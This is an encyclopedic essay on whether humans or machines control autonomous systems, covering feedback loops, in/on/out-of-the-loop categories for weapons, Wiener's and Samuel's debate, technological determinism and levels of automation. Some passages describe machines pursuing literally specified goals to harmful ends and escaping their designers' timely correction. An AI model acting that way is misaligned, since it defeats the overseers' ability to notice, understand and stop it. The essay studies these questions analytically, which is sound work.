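# Human versus machine control over autonomous systems: the categorical distinction and its critics

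## What it means for a human or a machine to be in control

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, homing weapons and AI agents, are machines that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. People who argue about them often sort them by whether a human or a machine is in control. The strict form of this test relies on the categorical distinction, the view that humans and machines are separate kinds of controller and that exactly one of them is in control of any system at any moment. Many people who warn about military AI, or about AI in general, assume some version of this view. Critics in engineering, philosophy and the social sciences reply that control over real systems is seldom located in one place. Part of the difficulty is the word "control" itself, which is hard to apply even to a thermostat.

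Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with 20, and switches the heating on if the room is too cold or off if it is warm enough. Then it measures again. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, comparing and acting a feedback loop, and they call the 20 degrees the set point. If the room is at 18 degrees, the error is 2, and the heating runs until the error is gone. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer, even though the thermostat has no information about windows. A boiler on a plain timer has no feedback loop, because it runs for an hour every morning regardless of the temperature.

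*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave the classic description of this kind of control. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's failed wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In the essay's account, feedback guides an object when the gap between its present state and its goal corrects what it does next. Feedback does not guide a clock in this sense, because its hands move in an orderly way but not towards a final state. Nor does it guide a gun, because hitting a target is not part of how the gun works, even if its owner has a purpose, and it can be fired at random. Feedback does guide a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism and, by the same reasoning, a thermostat.

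They also observed that someone who lifts a glass of water chooses a purpose, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. The person at the living room dial similarly picks a goal and leaves the movements to something else.

The thermostat, the person who set it and its designer can each be said to control the temperature. While everyone is asleep, only the thermostat switches the heating on and off. But the person who set it chose the temperature it maintains, and turning the dial to 16 would change the room even though the device worked just as well. The designer chose the range of the dial, the position of the sensor and how strongly the heating responds to a given error. Rosenblueth and colleagues show why the strength of the response matters with a machine that follows a moving light with too little damping. It overshoots, overcorrects and misses the light in ever larger swings,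 a fault that changing its goal would not fix.

None of the candidates for control of a room's temperature, such as the householder or the thermostat, controls everything that affects it, and none has to. The philosopher Michael Wheeler gives the example of a footballer who uses the wind to bend a free kick and controls the kick without controlling the wind. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler also takes from Daniel Dennett the idea that one can control a self-controlling thing without taking away its self-control, by arranging the outside conditions it responds to. A householder with a thermostat does roughly this. A defender of the categorical distinction can reply that if the question is divided finely enough, each part may have a single controller, the householder for the set point and the device for the switch.

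### Two senses of autonomy

A thermostat can act to meet a goal but cannot choose the goal. Much confusion about autonomous machines comes from using one word for both abilities.

Operational autonomy is a machine's capacity to carry out a task without human input while it runs. A thermostat has a little of it and a driverless car has a great deal. Moral autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by reasons, and many philosophers consider it necessary for responsibility. A thermostat has none, because it cannot consider whether 20 degrees is wasteful or too cold for a sick guest.

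Wheeler draws a similar distinction. He calls a system autonomous in a mild sense if people give it significant control in its own domain, as they do with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous agent would have to form its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. It need not be a moral agent, since a machine could in principle form its own plans and be unresponsive to every moral reason, which is roughly the superintelligence that people fear. Wheeler is clear that mild autonomy is not enough for blame, so one cannot hold a self-driving car responsible for a crash.

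He treats autonomy as a matter of degree, building on three measures from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden: how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise within the agent instead of coming from a designer, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. An ordinary thermostat scores zero on all three. A smart one that learns when the household gets up, and lowers the night temperature accordingly, scores above zero on the first. Whether an agent is choosing a goal or acting within one depends on which goal is considered. The smart thermostat seems to choose its set point, but it does so to provide comfort and lower the bill, and those goals came from the owner or the manufacturer.

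One sense of autonomy belongs to engineering and the other to a long European tradition of thought about reason and free will. In *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, Thomas Christian Bächle complains that arguments between the two camps are predictable, because one side defines autonomy as something human and then finds that machines lack it. He prefers to treat autonomy as a relation. Following the computer scientist Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, he separates self-sufficiency (an entity can look after itself) from self-directedness (it is free of outside control), and notes that nothing, including a person, is fully self-sufficient or fully self-directed. On that view the phrase "autonomous system" is a misnomer, because the autonomy lies in the arrangement of people and machines.

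### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers have a more practical vocabulary, which describes where the human stands in relation to a feedback loop. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) quotes an early use from 1965, when M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, divided control systems into closed loops without a human and loops containing one. DiNapoli also quotes the three-way version that Human Rights Watch applied to weapons in 2012. The human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, on the loop if the weapon acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and out of the loop if the weapon selects targets and fires without any human input. For machines in general, the human approves each action, supervises with the power to stop the machine, or takes no part while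 it runs. Human-factors engineers have scales with many more steps, but public argument mostly uses these three.

Whether a human is in the loop depends in practice on where somebody draws the loop, as a homing missile shows. An unguided rocket, like an arrow, cannot change course after launch, whereas a guided missile can (Palumbo, 2010, *Guest Editor's Introduction*). The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991, also has its own radar. The US defence official Joseph Chapa describes the sequence in an essay for the magazine Providence. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its radar, picks up the aircraft and works out the best course to intercept it. The pilot is outside the loop if it covers only the interception, but inside it if it includes the choice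 of target and the decision to launch, even though the missile is the same in both cases.

Whether a person is in the loop with a thermostat also depends on which process is meant. A sleeping householder is out of the loop for switching the heating but in the loop for choosing the 20-degree setting. DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in a car with adaptive cruise control, which brakes or slows on its own to keep its distance from the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is managing speed and distance while the driver watches.

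Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, thinks the confusion comes from conflating two levels of military decision. At the operational level, a commander approves a mission and authorises force. The tactical level concerns the use of a particular weapon against a particular target. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended American ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode if missiles arrive faster than a person can track them. In that mode nobody approves the individual shots, but Horowitz still finds human judgment in the decision to authorise the system and in the operator's decision to switch modes. He would drop the loop wording because it suggests a continuous tactical oversight that even older weapons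 never had.

This argument comes from someone who wants the US military to adopt more autonomy, but one can accept his description of the Phalanx without sharing that aim. A harder case for his approach is a Russian drone strike that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that operators directed the drone towards the station and software on board then picked the specific thing to hit, apparently propane tanks. People chose the target if it was the petrol station, but probably not if it was the tanks.

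DiNapoli points out that the positions set no standard for the quality of human involvement, so an operator who approves every request unread is in the loop just as much as one who studies each request. He would replace the test with "meaningful human control", which requires the involvement to be substantial. Chapa, writing in Providence, objects that anyone who starts from the machine's loop takes the machine's task as given and fits the human in around it, when the human task should come first.

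### Three claims about control

Arguments that humans are losing control to machines usually contain more than one claim, and the claims are easy to confuse. To keep them apart, let *h* be the degree of human control over a system at a given moment and *m* the degree of machine control, each ranging from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and let *a* be the machine's operational autonomy. This notation is the report's own, and using it does not imply that an instrument could measure control.

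- The categorical distinction: at any moment exactly one of *h* and *m* is above zero.
- The zero-sum assumption: *h* + *m* = 1, so whatever control the machine gains, humans lose.
- The break in control: there is some level of autonomy *a\** above which *h* = 0.

All of them also appear in discussions that don't use the notation. When Wheeler discusses self-driving cars, he observes that relinquishing control and not relinquishing it "look like all the available options", which is close to the categorical distinction. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes weapons that choose targets from sensor processing "rather than human input". A reader could easily take this to mean that only one party controls, though strictly the contrast concerns what triggers the attack. The zero-sum assumption is easier to see in dpa-AFX's *AI On Track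 To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*, which reports an October 2026 warning by Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, that AI was on its way to "crowding out human decision-making" in military affairs. As for the break, Wheeler reports the intuition that the gravest dangers begin only once a machine is a fully autonomous agent, so it would be useful to know when a machine has reached that point. This intuition is about danger rather than control as such, but it is easy to move from one to the other, especially for those who accept technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic with little room for human choice.

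It is reasonable to hold the claims together, because they are all true if control is like a baton. Whoever holds the baton has all the control. Humans hold it while machines are simple, and past a certain level of autonomy, *a\**, the machine holds it for good. Exactly one party is therefore in control at any time, and the two quantities always add up to 1. Under other pictures of control, some of the claims can be true while others are false.

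Suppose control passes gradually from humans to machines, with the human share *h* = 1/(1 + *a*) and the machine share *m* = *a*/(1 + *a*). Humans have all the control at *a* = 0, half at *a* = 1, and a tenth at *a* = 9. The shares always sum to 1, so the zero-sum assumption holds. The categorical distinction fails as soon as *a* rises above zero, because both parties then have some control. There is also no point at which machines take over completely, because *h* keeps shrinking as *a* grows but never reaches zero.

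Or suppose that machines are only tools and never control anything, while their owners control them rather badly, so that *h* = 0.4 and *m* = 0 at every level of autonomy, again with no break. The categorical distinction is true because exactly one party is in control, but the zero-sum assumption is false because *h* and *m* add up to only 0.4. The rest of what happens depends on weather, wear and luck.

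In a final case, a pilot and a flight computer each make the other more effective, with *h* and *m* both at 0.8. When the computer's autonomy reaches *a\**, the pilot can no longer affect it and *h* drops to zero. The break is real, but the other two claims are false, because below *a\** both parties were in control and the sum of *h* and *m* was 1.6.

These invented cases prove nothing about actual aircraft or weapons, but they show that refuting one claim does not by itself refute another. For example, showing that pilots and autopilots share control would refute the categorical distinction for aircraft, but it would not establish whether human control could end.

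### Blame, design and law

Whether a car can have only one controller at a time or several affects who can be blamed for a crash. An Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Wheeler lists the company, the designers, the engineers and the safety driver on board among those who might be blamed. If exactly one party controlled the car and that party was the machine, none of them was in control, and it is hard to see whom to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine has caused harm and no human can fairly be held responsible for it. If several parties controlled the car at once, the question would be how much each of them contributed, which is difficult to answer but familiar to courts.

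The zero-sum assumption is the one that matters most for designers. It implies that every function they automate takes some control away from the operator, so the way to keep people in charge is to automate less. If the assumption is false, some designs may increase both automation and human control, and it would be a mistake to give them up.

Unless there is a clear break between human and machine control, lawmakers must choose where to draw the line and defend their choice. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, and the American categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Horowitz adds that the US directive does not contain the words "human in the loop", and that his office left them out on purpose. According to a Department of Defense summary, designers must instead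 allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". In November 2026 the states that belong to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted. Even if they had agreed, the drafters of a rule against weapons that attack without human intervention would still have had to decide whether a pilot's decision to launch counts as intervention.

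## Theories of technology out of control, 1948–2015

The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Norbert Wiener, who had helped to describe feedback control in 1943, did more than anyone to turn that prediction into an argument about how machines work. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) gave the new field its name. In a 1952 paper, he still described machines as far less complex than the brain, and dangerous only insofar as they embodied human stupidity. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who became his critic, called that paper level-headed but complained that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" (Samuel, 1981). When Wiener lectured on those dangers in Chicago in December 1959, his main example was a kind of program that Samuel had written.

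### The program that beat its programmer

The program played checkers, or draughts. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the printed version of the lecture, begins with a simpler kind of game-playing machine, which scores each legal move by adding up features of the position it leads to:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* measures something about the board, such as pieces gained or freedom to move, and each *w* is a weight the programmer has fixed. The machine makes the move with the highest score. Opponents find it rigid, and a trick that beats it once will beat it again.

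A learning machine also works out between games which weights fit the games it won better than the games it lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pieces have a weight of 3 and mobility a weight of 1. A move that wins a piece but loses one point of mobility scores 2, and a quiet move that adds four points of mobility scores 4, so the machine makes the quiet move. If the machine then uses its past games to raise the weight for pieces to 6, without a person entering the new value, the scores become 5 and 4, and it takes the piece.

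Samuel reported in the abstract of his paper that the program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, without the correct weights or even their signs. Wiener put the time at 10 to 20 hours and noted that such machines were still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, but he concluded that they escape "from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". Samuel kept some control, since he could still switch his program off or rewrite it, but he could no longer count on foreseeing its moves or beating it.

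In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener compared this to an old theological puzzle about how God could lose a game to the Devil, whom he created. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019), Adam Elkus's survey of what people have meant by controlling technology, reduces Wiener's answer to three conditions: the legal moves must be knowable, there must be an unambiguous way to score them, and the player must be able to adjust its play to score higher. A machine that meets these conditions can learn to outplay its designer, although everything it can do derives from the designer.

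### Literal wishes and fast machines

Outside games, it is hard to write an unambiguous score that matches what people want. Wiener illustrated this with tales in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw," a man wishes for £200, and an official soon arrives with exactly that sum as consolation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener thought that a bottle factory programmed to maximize output could similarly bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. He was most worried about nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. Programmers would have to use war games instead, and if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that the country did not survive.

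None of these machines disobeys. The harm comes from the gap between what someone asked for and what they wanted, and people could often repair it if they saw the trouble in time. The other half of Wiener's argument is that they may not. He did not write it as a formula, but it amounts to a condition that anyone who hopes to prevent a disaster has to meet:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is irreversible

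An off switch that works is still useless if the operator learns of the problem too late to use it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his limbs.

This gives the supposed break in control a definite meaning, but the break need not coincide with autonomy. In one of Wiener's examples, a driver hits a wall before he can react, which requires no autonomy in the car. The bottle factory is slow by comparison, but its owner fails because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. A highly autonomous machine, on the other hand, would be fairly easy to correct if it worked for weeks, reported clearly every evening and did nothing irreversible. Autonomy matters mainly because it can lengthen the left side. A machine that has set its own weights takes longer to understand,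 and Wiener warned that people might understand it only after it had finished its task. He wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance. If people could not interfere once a machine had started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he observed, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience, so clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. He argued that as machines operate at a higher level, the machine dominance that Butler foresaw comes nearer. This is close to the zero-sum assumption, since the slave gains the control that the master loses. It seems to me the weakest part of the article, because a slave has wishes of his own and a checkers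 program has nothing like them.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in Science on 16 September 1960. In the extract printed in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who disagrees, he wrote, must believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion.

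Samuel's claim is consistent with his having written a program that could learn to beat him. Nobody typed in the 6 in the example above, but a programmer wrote the rule that turned a record of games into a 6. The opponents' moves were also an input, and the programmer did not write those. Samuel's main point still holds, because the program had no source of purposes apart from its instructions.

Samuel explained where a machine's behaviour comes from, but Wiener had asked whether anyone could foresee it and stop it. Wiener had criticised the same slogan, that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in, four months earlier. He observed that people who repeat it often take it to mean that humans can always intervene. That does not follow, because the owner of the bottle factory may have approved every instruction and still gone bankrupt.

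Samuel's reply is effective against the comparison with slavery. A program without wishes does not compete with people for control, so a person can lose control over it without the program gaining any. But this also counts against the assumption that control is zero-sum, and it does not answer Wiener's argument about speed and literal wishes.

Samuel never changed his position. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1981 he accused those who shared Wiener's outlook of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He acknowledged that Wiener's calm in 1952 had depended on expecting computers to remain severely limited, and that they had since outgrown many of those limits. He thought the calm conclusion was still valid. If so, it could now rest only on computers' lack of will, no longer on their crudeness, and their lack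 of will would not protect the bottle manufacturer.

### Ellul and Winner: losing control without a rebellion

Magazines of the time mostly portrayed machines as rebelling against people. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in Fortune, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had already developed a theory in which people could lose control of technology without any machine rebelling. He set it out in a 1954 book, published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. Ellul used "technique" to mean any method, in any field, that people have rationally worked out to be the most efficient, so the word covers advertising and office administration as well as machinery.

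Ellul thought that technique drives its own development. Once someone shows that one method gets better results than another, the choice is effectively made, and anyone who rejects the better method falls behind. Techniques also multiply without a plan, because each creates problems that require another. Cars, for example, cause traffic jams, which create a need for traffic engineers. Ellul concluded that technique had become independent of morals and politics, though he denied being a fatalist and thought people could still resist if they understood their situation. A weakness of the theory is that no method is "most efficient" until someone has chosen a goal. A city might build railways to move the most people per hour, or roads to spare them the walk to the station.

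The American political theorist Langdon Winner took a good deal from Ellul but looked more closely at how people lose control. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) traces his interest to December 1964, when a speaker at Berkeley urged students to put their bodies on the gears of "the machine", meaning the university as an institution.

In Winner's account, people adopt a technology for some purpose and then rearrange their work, laws and surroundings to suit it, until they can hardly do without it. They may then begin to adjust their ends to the means they already have, which Winner calls reverse adaptation. Suppose an electricity company builds large power stations to meet demand. The stations are expensive to leave idle, so the company advertises electric heating, and selling more electricity becomes a goal in its own right. This happens even though the power stations have no goals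 and people can still switch them off.

Elkus gives newer examples. People who use faulty software adapt their habits to the faults and eventually forget they are faults. Armies buy computer networks to decentralise, but generals then use the video links to command corporals. As combat speeds up, analysts advise handing still more control to machines. Elkus says soldiers behave as if a hostile computer were manipulating them, although no such computer exists.

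It is debatable whether all of this counts as losing control. Dependence makes a technology hard to give up, but someone who depends on central heating can still turn it down. Reverse adaptation is more troubling, because people whose goals have shifted to fit a machine will see nothing to correct. It is also harder to establish. Someone who buys a car to get to work and comes to enjoy long drives has adapted an end to a means, but few would say that he has lost control of anything. In his last chapter, Winner suggests something like a test, which he calls Luddism as epistemology. People would stop using a technology for a while to find out what they really needed it for.

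### From history to a particular machine

Critics often call theories like these technological determinism because they leave so little room for human choice. In 1994, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three versions. In the first, which is roughly Ellul's view, a society comes to value efficiency above everything else, so its own norms drive technology forward. The second stresses unintended consequences, as Winner does. In the third, laws of nature and earlier inventions fix a single sequence of later ones. Bimber considered only the third to be determinism in the strict sense, because the other two depend on what people value or fail to foresee.

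All three are claims about history. Writers on runaway machines often combine them with a different sort of claim:

- The claim about history: over the decades, technology as a whole follows its own course and societies adjust to it.
- The claim about a particular machine: once this machine is running, nobody can direct it or stop it.

A society may be unable to control which technologies it develops and still be able to control each machine in use, or the reverse. Perhaps no industrial society could have avoided inventing the thermostat, but any householder can turn one off. Conversely, even if parliaments could ban any weapon, a shell that had already been fired would still land.

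An argument for runaway autonomy typically slides between the two in the following way.

1. A checkers program learns to beat the person who wrote it.
2. Such programs keep improving, and no single person decides whether they do.
3. Therefore the machine is escaping from human control.
4. Therefore some machine will eventually act on its own, and nobody will be able to stop it.

The first step concerns a particular machine and is true. The second is about history and is at least plausible. The third is ambiguous, because "the machine" may mean a single device or machinery in general. The fourth applies a conclusion about machinery in general to a single device. Wiener comes close to this when he moves from checkers to Butler's "dominance of the machine". He has a separate argument about time for fast machines, but his general forecast does not follow from it.

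The word "technology" makes it easier to confuse losing control of a machine with losing control of a society. Winner points out that a 1909 Webster's dictionary defined it as the science of the industrial arts, while the 1961 edition defined it as "the totality of means employed by a people" to provide itself with material goods. In the later sense, the claim that technology is out of control could refer to a reactor or a civilisation.

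Someone who believes that nobody can halt technical progress may conclude that there is little point in giving a particular machine an off switch, even though the switch might work. Dotson (2015) examines how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable, and treats such beliefs as a political problem because they discourage democratic choice.

### The constructivist objection

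In the 1980s a group of sociologists known as social constructivists attacked the claim about history. They argued that technology has no logic of its own and that people with different interests shape it. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle to make this case in 1984. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s for its speed and danger, while many women and older riders thought it unsafe. The air tyre was first meant to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not mind, and they accepted it only after riders using it began winning races. Several designs competed at the time, and which counted as better depended on the rider, although in hindsight the history looks like a steady advance towards the modern bicycle.

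Constructivists disagree about how much social interpretation explains. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey distinguishes strong constructivism, mild constructivism and actor-network theory, which describes people and things in the same terms. The strong form explains a technology's success and effects entirely by how social groups interpret it. The mild form explains them partly by the device's properties, and is much easier to defend, because a bicycle that has lost a wheel will not keep its rider upright however people interpret it.

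Winner agreed that people shape technology, but in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993) he complained that constructivists explained how devices arise and largely ignored how the devices then affect communities, everyday life and people's sense of themselves. A historian may know which riders wanted the air tyre, for example, without knowing how bicycles changed village courtship. Elkus adds, following Winner, that anyone who explains a technology's origins has to decide whose interests were relevant. Soldiers and bureaucrats did much to shape the computer, but hippies took it up as well.

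A story that Winner himself made famous shows how badly inferences from origins can go wrong. In 1980 he repeated the claim that the New York planner Robert Moses had ordered low bridges over the roads to Long Island so that buses full of poor and black passengers could not reach the beaches. Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the story "turns out to be counterfactual". Elkus takes this as support for Winner's later position, since people had attributed a real social consequence to a plausible but mistaken origin. But the case also supports the constructivists. Regulations already kept buses off those parkways, so part of the effect attributed to the bridges came from a rule that officials could have changed.

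Not all constructivists were as indifferent to consequences as Winner suggested. Aibar replied in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* that constructivists were increasingly aware of practical problems, citing Bijker's recent work. Even at its best, though, the constructivist objection applies only to the claim about history, because knowing whose interests shaped a missile does not help anyone to call it back.

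### Competition as a cause

The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015), in *On Technological Determinism*, thought that constructivists had dismissed determinism too quickly. He suggested that both sides could be right at different scales. Someone who studies one workshop over five years will see choices and accidents, while someone who compares whole societies over centuries will see them converge on similar technologies. Dafoe attributed this convergence to what he called military-economic adaptationism. Because states and firms compete, those that adopt a technology with a military or economic advantage tend to grow, and the others copy them, lose ground or disappear. The surviving arrangements come to look as if technology had dictated them, although people made every decision.

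Japan is a rough example. Its rulers severely restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, which they could do as long as no stronger power forced them to open the country. American steam warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had built railways, factories and a modern navy. The Japanese could still have refused to change in 1853, but refusing had become much more dangerous.

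An invented game shows how people can keep their ability to choose and still reach an outcome none of them wants. Two rival states each decide whether a human must approve every shot their weapons fire. If both keep the human, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one removes the human, it gets 4 because its weapons are faster, and the other gets 1. If both remove the human, each gets 2. Each state does better by removing the human whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its human and 2 instead of 1 if the rival doesn't. Both therefore get 2 when they could have had 3. A treaty that imposed a penalty of 2 for removing the human would reduce the payoffs for doing so to 2 and 0, and each state would then do better to keep the human whatever its rival did.

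Competition of this kind could connect the claim about history with the claim about a particular machine. If faster weapons win wars, rivals have a motive to field weapons that act before anyone can notice a mistake, understand it and respond, which is the situation Wiener feared. But whether people can still stop a given weapon depends on how it works and how its operators use it, and nobody can infer that from a theory of history.

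The role of competition is also easy to overstate. The spread of a technology may seem inevitable in retrospect, and *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without admitting it. Rivals sometimes agree to restrain themselves, as states did in 1972 when they adopted a convention banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, so the case is evidence that governments can refuse a technology, but also that competition makes it hard for them to keep refusing.

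## Dividing tasks between people and machines, 1951–2020

From the 1950s, psychologists offered engineers practical advice on questions such as whether a person or a computer should keep two aircraft apart. Theories of runaway technology were little help with these questions. The psychologists first treated people and machines as separate kinds of component with different strengths, and asked which should do which job. By 2020 many of their successors thought this was the wrong question, although regulators still had good reasons to ask it.

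### The Fitts list

In 1951 ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University drew up a research programme for the American board planning a new air traffic control system. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) described four ways to divide the work between people and machines. The system could be fully automatic, with no role for people. People could watch an automatic system and take over in an emergency, or perform a few critical functions while machines did the rest. Or they could stay in charge, with better displays and computers to help them.

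To choose between these roles, the group compared what people and the machines of the day did well.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly and erasing it completely |
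| storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| inductive reasoning | doing many things at once |
| exercising judgment | |

Some entries were based on measurements. The human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. But when experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air and then showed them their instruments, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft, much longer than an autopilot would have taken. Other entries, the group admitted, were little better than informed opinion.

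Designers following the list literally would compare people and machines on each function and assign it to whichever does it better. This applies the categorical distinction one function at a time, because each function goes to exactly one party. But one party need not control the whole system. If a computer works out arrival times and a controller decides which aircraft lands first, each has its own function, but the flow of traffic depends on both.

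Fitts's group did not take the list so literally. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and declined to guess what later ones might do. They also had serious doubts about the second role, in which people watch and wait. People with little to do become bored and inattentive, and a controller cannot take over sensibly without knowing where the aircraft are and where they were shortly before. Pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their skill at flying by hand. The group preferred to have machines monitor people. The controller would still direct the traffic, but equipment might, for example, prevent the controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

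Most of these warnings were forgotten, while the list became famous as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reviews sixty years of objections to the list. In one of the sharpest, Jordan argued in 1963 that comparing people with machines would lead designers to remove people altogether. Jordan reasoned that the comparison requires describing a person's task in a machine's terms, and that an engineer who can describe a task that exactly can usually build something that does it better. Fitts had made much the same point a year earlier, and had called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

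De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of what designers do, not as a method for them to follow. It does fairly well as a theory, since designers mostly gave machines the routine work and left diagnosis and planning to operators. They also reply to Jordan that the human column contains exactly those abilities that nobody could describe mechanically. That reply has become less convincing over time. Even in 2011 they acknowledged that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers, and that computers could beat people at recognising faces in some circumstances. If the human column gets shorter whenever engineers make progress, it cannot provide a lasting reason to keep people in control. A lasting reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as the need for a person who can answer for the result.

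### Ten levels and four functions

The list also had no place for a task that a person and a machine do together. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked at MIT, met this problem under the sea. Deep diving was expensive and dangerous, but nobody could yet build a robot that would do a diver's work alone, so they needed a way to describe the arrangements in between. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. Their scale of ten levels became the standard one. In the version that later writers usually reprint, it runs roughly as follows:

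1. The person makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
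8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The three positions around the loop fit this scale fairly well. The person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at level 10. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place, because someone who learns of an action afterwards cannot stop it but may be able to stop the next one.

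A single scale makes the zero-sum assumption look natural, since each step up seems to transfer control from the person to the computer. But in the late 1970s, engineers in Sheridan's laboratory distinguished between trading control and sharing it. An operator who started a stored routine for unscrewing a nut traded control to the computer, and could take it back by pulling on the control stick. The operator and the computer shared control when they worked on the same task at the same time, so control did not simply pass from one to the other.

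A higher level also does not always mean less human control. Suppose one system closes a valve unless the operator objects within a second. Another closes the valve and then reports it, but the operator can reopen it an hour later without harm. The first system is at level 6 and the second at level 7, yet the operator has more practical control over the second. That control depends on Wiener's comparison between the time people need and the time left before the damage is irreversible, and the scale omits both.

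A further weakness is that one system can be highly automated in some respects and hardly at all in others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), therefore divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A designer proposes a combination of levels and considers first how it would affect the people involved, including their workload, awareness of the situation and skills, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

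The following example compares two imaginary systems for keeping aircraft apart. The illustrative scores run from 1 (the person does everything) to 10 (the machine does everything).

| Function | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 9 | 3 |
| Analysing it | 8 | 2 |
| Deciding | 2 | 8 |
| Acting | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

System A tracks the aircraft, predicts which will come too close to each other, and highlights them on a screen. The controller works out how to separate them and radios the pilots. In System B, the controller watches the traffic with little help and reports a conflict to the computer, which selects a manoeuvre and transmits it to the aircraft unless the controller quickly cancels it.

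Both systems are at level 5, but they differ in nearly every way that matters to the controller. If System A's sensors miss an aircraft, the controller will probably miss it too, however good their judgment. System B's controller may see the danger but have too little time to stop a bad manoeuvre. Controllers using System A will gradually lose practice at spotting conflicts, and those using System B will lose practice at resolving them. A law that required a person to choose every manoeuvre would allow System A and forbid System B.

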